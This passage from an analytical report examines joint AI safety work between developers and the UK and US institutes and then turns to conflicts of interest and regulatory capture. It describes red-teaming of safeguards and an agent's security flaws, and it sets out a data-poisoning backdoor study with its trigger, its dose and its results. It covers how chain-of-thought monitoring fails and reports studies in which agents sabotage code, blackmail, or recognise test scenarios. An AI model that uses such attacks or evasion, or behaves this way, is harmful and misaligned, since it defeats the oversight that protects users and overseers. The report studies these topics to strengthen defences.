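The institutes concluded that o1 was about as capable as existing models overall, though somewhat better at cryptography. In cybersecurity, o1 scored ten percentage points higher than the best comparison model on the American test but ten points lower on the British one. The American lead amounts to four challenges out of 40, including three in cryptography that no other model solved. The British institute had written 32 of its 47 challenges privately, so they were less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Either result alone would have been misleading,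 which supports the earlier argument for keeping separate tests even when testers work together.

The institutes' test of o1 had several weaknesses. The version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They worked around this, but warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. NIST called the findings preliminary because time and resources were short. The British institute did not publish its biology results, so the only public ones come from the American institute. On its questions, o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models and improved when it had access to specialist software.

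In its account, NIST mentions no change that OpenAI made because of the test. The institutes may have reassured OpenAI, and they practised working together, but neither is a safety improvement.

### Repairing safeguards together

The later work on safeguards has a much better record of getting flaws fixed. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described months of work in which AISI and CAISI tried to break the companies' safeguards and reported what they found.

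CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product, which helped its staff understand the design, and then tested the released version. It found two new security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but after further work it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

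AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some of these weaknesses by changing the product and others by correcting how it enforced its rules. It also retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content.

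Anthropic's work with the two institutes centred on its Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks. AISI and CAISI tested several versions with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company patched some weaknesses and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one finding, it redesigned the architecture of its safeguards because a patch would have stopped a single attack but not similar ones.

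Very little of this would have been possible for someone with an ordinary account. The companies gave the institutes several kinds of non-public access, and each had a practical use:

- With **prototypes of safeguards**, testers could find a weakness before the safeguard went into service.
- With **models that had their guardrails removed**, testers could measure how harmful an unprotected answer would be, and so how much a safeguard was achieving.
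- With **several levels of protection**, testers could start with an undefended model and add one defence at a time.
- With **scores and reasoning from the monitoring systems**, testers could see how close an attempt had come to succeeding, where an outsider sees only a refusal.
- With **internal documents**, including rules on what a model should refuse, testers could concentrate on the most dangerous gaps.

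OpenAI also stopped its system from banning AISI's accounts, which would otherwise have ended the tests early. AISI agreed that in-depth access made the work possible, and NIST (2025) credited CAISI's research with concrete security improvements.

Such access makes the danger harder to judge. OpenAI noted that malicious users would have been much less likely to find some of the failures AISI found, since they lack the same information and expertise. Some of the reports may therefore describe flaws that no real attacker would have found for years, so a dozen reports should not be taken to mean that many disasters were averted. Fixing the flaws is still worthwhile, because attackers improve and information leaks.

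According to OpenAI, AISI judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, building an attack that worked across the whole system took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have spotted and banned a real attacker. This is the closest any of these projects has come to a before-and-after measurement. But OpenAI was also running its own tests and working with other outside groups over the same period, and its three testing campaigns on biological safeguards totaled more than 5,000 hours. Nobody has published how much of the improvement came from AISI's work.

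Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier to detect attempts at nuclear misuse of Claude. The NNSA brought expertise that AI companies mostly lack. Anthropic deployed the classifier and reported that early data suggested it worked well in real conversations. It also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, which would let other developers build similar protection.

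### The data-poisoning study

Joint papers usually address more general questions than tests of one company's product do. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, together studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training text so that the model later misbehaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a roughly fixed number of documents was enough. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison.

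The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, including 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught it to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. To allow for chance, they ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

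The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. Anthropic calculates that the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. For the smallest model, at 20 tokens per parameter, they would make up about 0.0035%, more than 20 times the share. If the attack's success had depended on this share, an attacker would have needed more than 5,000 documents to affect the largest model as strongly as 250 affected the smallest.

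The pattern was clearest with 500 documents, which affected all four model sizes similarly. With 250, the smallest model still produced plenty of gibberish, but noticeably less than the others. Souly and colleagues saw the same dynamics when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training.

The study tested a fairly harmless behaviour in models far smaller than the best commercial ones. It is unclear whether the number of documents needed stays constant for larger models, or for more complicated aims such as getting a model to ignore its safety rules, which earlier research had found harder to achieve. Developers still have good reason to look for suspicious documents in small numbers as well as large.

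In the spillover model, this research has a high β, since most developers train on text from the internet and can use the finding for free. The study didn't depend on secrets. The researchers trained their own models, and Anthropic's example of a poisoned document begins with text from the Pile, a public collection. The scarce inputs were computing power and expertise. Anthropic explains that earlier studies were small because training models from scratch is expensive, so one well-funded organisation could probably have done this study alone. Pooling resources may still have made it happen sooner, since somebody had to decide it was worth paying for.

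### Agreement on monitoring chains of thought

A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) that reading this text gives people a useful but fragile way to notice when a model intends to misbehave. This position paper also sets out a research agenda, but it reports no new experiments.

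The paper's 41 authors are an unusual group for a field of competing companies. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, one each at Meta and Amazon, and six, including the first author, at AISI. Writing it didn't require access to a competitor's models, and a single company could have made the same argument. But a company that publicly calls this kind of monitoring valuable has reason to suspect that rivals will abandon it for faster methods. This resembles a stag hunt, in which each player cooperates only if it expects the others to, and signatures from all the main competitors provide some of that reassurance.

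The paper influenced later work. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on the subject in January 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites that brief, along with a September 2026 Fortune article about safety experts' warnings that the new design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor. A shared statement evidently doesn't stop a signatory's employer from choosing a design that puts the agreed goal at risk.

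Technical progress is also reducing the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the text may omit the relevant information, the text may include it but be hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. The paper treats missing information as the most urgent problem because no monitor can make up for it. Its experiments suggest that developers can train models to keep their reasoning informative, but further training or deliberate evasion might undo the gains.

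### The Google DeepMind memorandum and later results

Google DeepMind and AISI had worked together on testing since AISI began, and both contributed to the chain-of-thought paper. On 11 December 2025 they signed a memorandum of understanding that extended their cooperation to basic research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists four terms: shared access to Google DeepMind's proprietary models, data and ideas; joint reports and publications; more research by mixed teams; and technical discussions.

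They also name three subjects. The first is monitoring chains of thought. The second is socioaffective misalignment, in which a model follows instructions correctly but still harms the user's wellbeing. The third is AI's effect on the economy, which the partners plan to study by simulating real work tasks, having experts score them, and sorting them by features such as complexity. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only the first and third as initial areas, so work on emotional effects may have had a lower priority. Neither announcement sets a date for results or specifies how much model access AISI will get.

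In one published study with Anthropic, UK AISI tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research if a company used them as research assistants. It found no case of deliberate sabotage. AISI had built software to make the tests resemble real use, and the models could not reliably tell ordinary tasks run through that software from the originals. They could still recognise some of the scenarios designed to tempt them, so their good behaviour in those scenarios is weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use.

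*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) was less reassuring. It describes four kinds of failure in frontier models acting as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Its five authors came from Anthropic, AISI, the research programme MATS and the company Theorem. The paper updates a 2025 study, adding new failures to the blackmail that researchers had already seen. Together, the two projects show that results depend heavily on which situations testers think to try, which is a reason to want testers from more than one organisation.

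### Whether cooperation made research faster

None of these projects included a controlled comparison with what the parties would have found alone, and when, so their results can't show whether cooperation sped up the research. The next best approach is to ask what each project needed that a single party did not have.

| Project | Access or knowledge that one party lacked | Could one party have done it alone? | Known result |
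|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic exchange | The rival's tests, and relaxed outer safeguards | Partly, since the models were public | Confirmation of known problems, some new scenarios |
| Joint test of o1 | The model before release | The institutes could have tested it after release | No reported change to the model |
| AISI and CAISI safeguard work | Prototypes, unprotected models, internal scores | The institutes could not; the companies had tested and missed some flaws | Many repairs and one redesign |
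| Nuclear classifier | The government's nuclear expertise | Probably not | A classifier in service on Claude |
| Data-poisoning study | Nothing secret | Yes, with enough money and staff | A lower estimate of what an attack requires |
| Chain-of-thought paper | Nothing secret | The argument yes, the joint endorsement no | Further research and a Forum brief |

The safeguard work is the strongest evidence for joint research. CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI had tested and released it. Someone else might have found them later, either a researcher seeking a bug bounty or an attacker. Joint testing more clearly saved time on the flaws AISI found in prototypes, because other outsiders could not have tested those versions.

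If the aim is to discover something new, the case for joint work is weakest for the chain-of-thought paper, which is valuable mainly for coordination. The cross-company exchange is an intermediate case. Each company could have bought access to the other's models and run most of its tests without permission, but the exchange gave it relaxed safeguards and the rival's own set of tests. The different results for o4-mini suggest that the rival's tests were worth having.

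Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Before an exchange, each company could deposit a sealed list of the faults it already knew about in its models. Afterwards, a third party could compare the list with the rival's findings. Suppose a company knew of 20 faults and its partner found 12, of which eight were already on the list. The partner has then added four. If the two searches were independent, the overlap also gives an estimate of how many faults exist in total:

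20 × 12 / 8 = 30

Together the two testers have found 24 faults, so about six remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Both testers tend to find the easiest faults, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, but even a rough estimate would be more informative than a list of successes.

Measuring speed would take a different study design. An institute could split its testers into two teams of similar skill, give only one team non-public access, and record how many hours each took to find its first serious flaw. A research fund such as AISI's Alignment Project could compare the later work of applicants who narrowly won a grant with that of applicants who narrowly missed one.

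Anthropic gave AISI early versions of its safeguards in 2025 but kept a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Comparing the models may help show how much early access matters. If it matters as much as both sides said in 2025, AISI should find more unrepaired weaknesses in Mythos 5.1, once it gets the model, than it found in earlier models at the same stage. The comparison would be rough because the models differ in many other ways, and it would require AISI and Anthropic to publish what they find.

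## Conflicts of interest in joint research

Almost everything the public knows about these projects comes from the companies and institutes that ran them, all of which had something to gain from a good result. The findings may still be right, but readers need to know what the testers wanted besides an accurate answer. Most of the relevant definitions and evidence come from medicine, which has faced this problem for decades because drug companies pay for much of the research on their own drugs.

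### What a conflict of interest is

*The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, which for a safety institute is finding out how dangerous a model is. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest. Rules usually focus on money because it is the easiest to measure.

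A conflict of interest exists as soon as there is a risk of misconduct, even if none ever occurs. A tester who owns OpenAI shares still has a conflict of interest when grading an OpenAI model fairly. Thompson argues for ignoring motives because investigating them would be intrusive and outsiders could rarely establish them, since people don't always know their own.

Some professionals argue that others should judge their work, not their finances. Thompson answers that most people affected by the work can't judge it, and that those who can may only find problems after the damage is done. This applies strongly to tests of unreleased models, which hardly anyone else can repeat.

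Bias is a distortion of judgement, and it can arise without a conflict of interest, for example when testers trust their own method too much. Corruption is misconduct, such as taking a bribe. Regulatory capture is a broader problem in which an industry steers a public body or policy away from the public interest, and conflicts of interest among officials are only one way this can happen.

Thompson rates a conflict's severity by how likely it is to affect judgement and how much harm would follow. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is larger, the relationship is longer and closer, and the professional has more discretion. The harm is greater when the consequences spread widely and nobody independent can review the decision. By these standards, conflicts of interest in testing frontier models are severe, even where little money changes hands.

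### Company money in the Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for outside research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The fund began with about £15 million from public bodies, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the total to more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The announcement gives no figure for Microsoft.

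This money goes to researchers and doesn't pay for AISI's own testing, so the conflict is indirect. AISI's staff test the donors' models, and they have a reason to keep donors happy if they want the fund to grow. A grantee who hopes for more money has a reason to avoid research that would embarrass a donor. The fund also offers grantees venture capital from private backers, who may want a financial return as well as good science.

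UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. AISI staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, which expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. It is unclear how much a corporate funder's score affects those decisions.

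OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could support. This is believable because AISI had planned to notify applicants in November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. Anthropic and Amazon joined at the start, so they can't make the same defence.

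The fund has seven advisers, who UK AISI says will "guide the direction and research focus". Three have ties that a reader might want to know about:

- Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls the company. Fortune (2025) reported that he would also have full rights to observe the for-profit company's board meetings. The British government's list of advisers mentions only his post at Carnegie Mellon University.
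- Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which AISI tests but which is not among the fund's listed backers.
- Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the first 60 grants.

None of this shows that the advisers chose grants, and excluding everyone with such ties would leave out some of the people who know the field best. The advisers' influence on the research agenda still deserves attention, because a company has no need to suppress an awkward result if nobody funds the study that would produce it. Thompson argues that peer review is better at checking individual projects than the overall direction of research.

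The first grants don't seem chosen to protect the products of the fund's corporate backers. For example, LawZero is building Scientist AI, in which one component learns to act as little as possible on its own initiative, while the backers sell increasingly autonomous agents. OpenAI also said it wanted to support research that would matter if today's dominant methods failed. AISI has since closed applications and thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* mentions plans for other academic grants.

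### How access can influence an institute

Access to models is harder to replace than money. AISI uses this access to recruit staff, and its most useful safeguard work depended on prototypes and unprotected models that were unavailable to customers. A company can withdraw access at any time, so an institute about to publish a harsh finding has to consider whether it will get access to the company's next model. Neither AISI nor CAISI is known to have softened a finding for this reason.

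Published results can become misleading even if every tester is honest. Suppose a company works with ten testers. Five are strict and report serious faults in 80% of the models they examine, while five are lenient and report them in 40%. The average across all ten is 60%. If the company stops inviting the strict testers, the average falls to 40%, although the remaining testers apply the same standards as before and the models are no safer.

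A company that refuses access also loses free expert testing and some credibility, especially if the institute tells the public. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 the obstacle was the US government, which had for months been influencing who could use new models. On 26 June, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described power shifting from the companies to the government.

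Anthropic followed this pattern with Mythos 5.1, announcing that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that on 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

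Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic appeared to have complied, and neither company would comment.

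The security argument has some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could find them in American government systems, and officials would want time to fix them before more people had the model. But this is a weak reason to keep out AISI in particular, an allied agency that had safely received the first Mythos model in April. With a delay, AISI loses access during the weeks before release, when its findings could still change the model. Once the model is on general sale, AISI can buy access like any other customer.

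On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Trump's representatives and both companies did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the reversal may have been part of a wider change of attitude. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Britain was preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

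The dispute lasted 17 days in public, and there is no sign that AISI provoked it. Good relations with the companies didn't protect the institute, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington too. If AISI found a serious danger in a model that American agencies had already cleared, publishing the finding could embarrass the government that influences its access to the next model. British ministers have a similar reason to be careful about criticising American AI policy.

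The companies have their own reasons to please the administration. According to Bloomberg, the US government blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A request from the same government is hard to refuse, even if the company would like AISI's help.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its dependence is more direct. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that someone had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. A company usually prefers to keep bad results private, and a government may also have reasons to do so.

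### People who work for both sides

AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know how frontier models work, which outsiders mostly don't. They may also own shares in their former employer, have friends there or hope to go back. A tester who wants a job at a company has a conflict of interest even if the company hasn't offered one.

Paul Christiano's career shows how close developers and government institutes can become. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government as a senior technical adviser at CAISI. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported. The OpenAI Foundation described his CAISI post as continuing and said that in that role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI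 and from all model evaluations.

The recusal is rightly broad, because someone on OpenAI's board also has an interest in how Anthropic's and Google's models perform. It removes the most obvious conflict but also takes one of the government's best-qualified evaluators off evaluations. It isn't clear whether standards that affect the whole industry count as matters related to OpenAI. Recusal also can't erase what he may have learned about competitors' models while testing them.

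In April 2026, the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote that the administration ousted him after four days. A Commerce Department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

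Very recent employment at a company that CAISI tests is a legitimate concern. A required waiting period would have addressed it, but would have to apply to former staff of every company. If the Post was right, the White House objected to one company in particular, so the next director has a reason to avoid seeming friendly to it. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns and came from outside the AI companies, resigned after three months.

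### Companies that grade their rivals

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each had a commercial reason to make the other's look bad. Each also had a reason to be lenient, since it knew the other was about to publish results from testing its models. There is no reason to think these opposing pressures cancel out. Two companies that test each other every year might become reluctant to criticize each other.

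Findings that go against a tester's interest are easier to believe, and both companies published some. OpenAI blamed its own automatic grader for most of Claude's shortfall on the jailbreak test, and Anthropic rated o3 about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4. Neither company simply declared itself the winner, but one exchange is too little evidence to show how rivals generally behave.

Companies could reduce the problem by fixing the tests and scoring rules before seeing any results, and by having someone else grade a sample of the answers without knowing which company's model wrote them. The grader might still recognize a model by its writing style.

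### What sponsorship does to research

The best evidence that funding affects results comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

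The main measure was the risk ratio, which divides how often an outcome occurs in sponsored studies by how often it occurs in independent ones. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do.

| What the review compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
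| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The confidence interval for harms includes 1, so it is unclear whether sponsorship affects results on harms. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment, and did not clearly differ from other studies on the remaining standard checks. The reviewers infer that sponsorship introduces a bias that these checks miss.

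One possible explanation is that sponsors choose questions and comparisons that suit their products. Companies may also pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed, which would raise the ratio without distorting any individual study. The lower agreement between results and conclusions is harder to explain innocently, because it suggests some sponsored papers presented their results too favorably.

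Studies of industry funding in other fields vary in their results. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which the odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer paid for the work. If half of independent papers were favourable, 80% to 89% of sponsored ones would be.

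Of 35 studies that directly tested a drink's effects, 16 were funded by industry alone, and none of those reached an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did. If funding made no difference, the chance that all seven would be among those 19 would be less than 1%. In surgery, however, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that five studies found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not.

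AI safety research seems to have no comparable review, and one would be hard to carry out. Clinical trials are often similar enough to combine, and most list their funders, whereas AI evaluations use different tests on models that companies replace within months. A review would also need evaluations free of company influence for comparison, but even government institutes usually depend on companies for early access.

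The small number of evaluations is another obstacle. If half of independent evaluations are favourable, a study would need roughly 200 evaluations in each group to detect an effect as large as the one on drug effectiveness. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, and not all of them were public.

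The medical figures can't be used to estimate how biased joint AI research is. A drug company wants a trial to show that its product works, whereas an AI company may want testers to find flaws before attackers do. But AI companies have more control over access to the systems being studied than drug makers have over access to drugs already on sale. The main lesson that carries over from medicine is that good technical methods don't rule out a sponsor's influence.

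### When disclosure makes advice worse

The usual remedy is to disclose the conflict and let readers judge for themselves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. People estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers helped them, but some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. Disclosing this conflict could leave the people guessing worse off. They didn't discount the advice enough, and the advisers exaggerated more because they felt disclosure gave them permission and expected people to discount what they said.

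As a hypothetical example, suppose the jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24, and the other person takes off $1 and guesses $23. After disclosure, the adviser suggests $28, and the other person takes off $3 and guesses $25. Disclosure makes the other person more sceptical, but their error grows from $3 to $5.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in laboratories that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Disclosure laws have also had mixed effects, according to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021). A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs. After a federal law took effect, average payments from drug companies to prescribers barely changed, but the companies paid more to fewer doctors.

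These experiments involved individual advice, whereas a scientific report can be criticised by other experts. Even so, readers who learn that a company supplied a model and helped edit the report don't know how much to adjust the findings. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later reported that it helps to show people biased and unbiased advice side by side. A developer's test results could appear next to an institute's results on the same model, with the reasons for any disagreement.

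### Recusal, pooled money and a right of access

Recusal works for individuals when enough other people can do the job. The New England Journal of Medicine once refused to publish articles by authors with financial conflicts. According to The Independent's *Subtle hand of interest*, the journal then found it almost impossible to publish editorials on some subjects, such as dermatology, where every possible author had ties to industry. AI safety also has a small pool of experts, and an institute as a whole can't recuse itself from every company whose models it exists to test.

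Pooled funds weaken the link between each donor and each recipient. A researcher who offends OpenAI risks only OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. Pooling offers less protection against interests that all donors share, such as avoiding calls for slower development. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum supports, gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients. One was Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier developers' models. A pooled fund would be more independent if companies committed their money several years ahead and could not score applications.

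AISI could also do without company money. The whole £27 million fund equals 7.5% of AISI's £360 million in government funding, and OpenAI's £5.6 million equals less than 2%. Returning OpenAI's money without replacing it would eliminate funding for roughly 12 of the 60 projects at the average grant size, but Britain could replace it at modest expense.

Refusing privileged access would do far more damage, because it would end most joint work on safeguards. Thompson accepts that serving the primary interest sometimes requires a conflict, as when the inventor of a treatment has to help design its trial. In that case he recommends managing the conflict through independent oversight, and he warns that managing it without such oversight amounts to permitting it.

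A legal right to examine models before release would remove much of a company's power to punish a critical institute. A reluctant company could still withhold prototypes and internal scores and provide only the model. A British law would also have limited power over an American company. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but the company could delay its British launch, and the US government could still object to sharing the model.

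As a simpler first step that needs no new law, institutes could regularly publish a list of the models they asked to test, which ones they received and when, and who refused the rest. Companies and governments could still refuse, but outsiders could see whether access tended to shrink after a critical report.

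## Regulatory capture and government AI institutes

An industry can steer public policy in its favor even when no official has a conflict of interest. Some critics see signs of such regulatory capture in the close ties between AI companies and the government institutes, although neither AISI nor CAISI can make or enforce rules. Whether the charge is fair depends partly on the definition of capture, and the most careful one is hard to meet.

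### A test for capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and benefit most from it. Readers have linked him with the idea of "regulatory capture" ever since, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase. In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) defines the term narrowly as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them, and broadly as special interests affecting state action of any kind.

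The broad sense would cover a company that simply wins a good argument. Carpenter and Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask for more. Their definition, which Wallach discusses in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, amounts to a test with three parts:

1. The critic can state and defend a public interest that the policy should serve.
2. Policy, as written or as applied, consistently or repeatedly moves away from that interest and towards the industry's.
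3. The industry caused the move, intentionally and by its own action.

Even proven corruption may not be enough to show that an industry has captured its regulator. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, officials of the US Minerals Management Service had taken bribes and gifts from people at the companies they regulated. But Christopher Carrigan, who studied the agency for the same book, found that its policy of putting energy production first had broad public support. The bribes therefore don't show that the oil industry turned the agency away from what the public wanted.

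Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case passes their test without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, which limited competition between American airlines, comes closest. Wallach complains that people use the word "capture" to avoid an argument. Calling an agency captured lets the critic avoid showing why its policy is bad, and makes anyone who defends it look like they are serving the industry.

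Capture can also be weak or strong. Under weak capture, the industry reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. Suppose a testing law, as first drafted, would bring the public net benefits of £100 million a year. The capture is weak if lobbying cuts this to £60 million, and strong if lobbying turns it into a net loss of £10 million.

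Stigler's followers mostly worried about rules that protect established companies. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens or prevents rules. Carpenter sees signs of this at the Food and Drug Administration, which relies on fees from drug companies. He argues that this reliance let the industry shape the debate about drug regulation and led to hurried reviews. AISI and CAISI raise a similar worry because they rely on companies for access, though not for fees.

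### Pressure, information and shared outlook

An industry can influence officials through threats or rewards, such as the prospect of a job, or because it knows more than they do. In a model by Nolan McCarty, another contributor to the book, the subject is so complex that the regulator depends on the companies' expertise, which lets the companies effectively dictate the rules. (McCarty calls this "weak capture" too, but he means the mechanism, not the amount of harm.) Wallach objects that the model assumes companies fully understand the social costs of their own behaviour. That assumption is especially doubtful in AI, where developers regularly learn about their models' faults from outsiders.

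Cultural capture occurs when officials come to see things as the industry does because they admire its leaders, share a background with its staff or want to avoid quarrels with people they meet every week. It doesn't require the industry to threaten officials or know more than they do. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed 39 studies and grouped the explanations under closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. AISI recruits from the companies and has held weekly meetings with OpenAI, so closeness and networks are part of its design. Cultural capture is also the kind most likely to fail the third part of the test, since nobody has to intend it.

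### What policy experts saw

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is about industry influence on American AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews held in early 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, grant-makers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were with experts from Britain and the EU. The researchers approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees looked at a list of ways to influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

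| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A company promotes its own safety policy as the model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately or at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies pay for laboratories and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | A developer withholds facts about its training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians defer to a famous chief executive |
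| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor articles and host events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investor funds candidates who oppose regulation |

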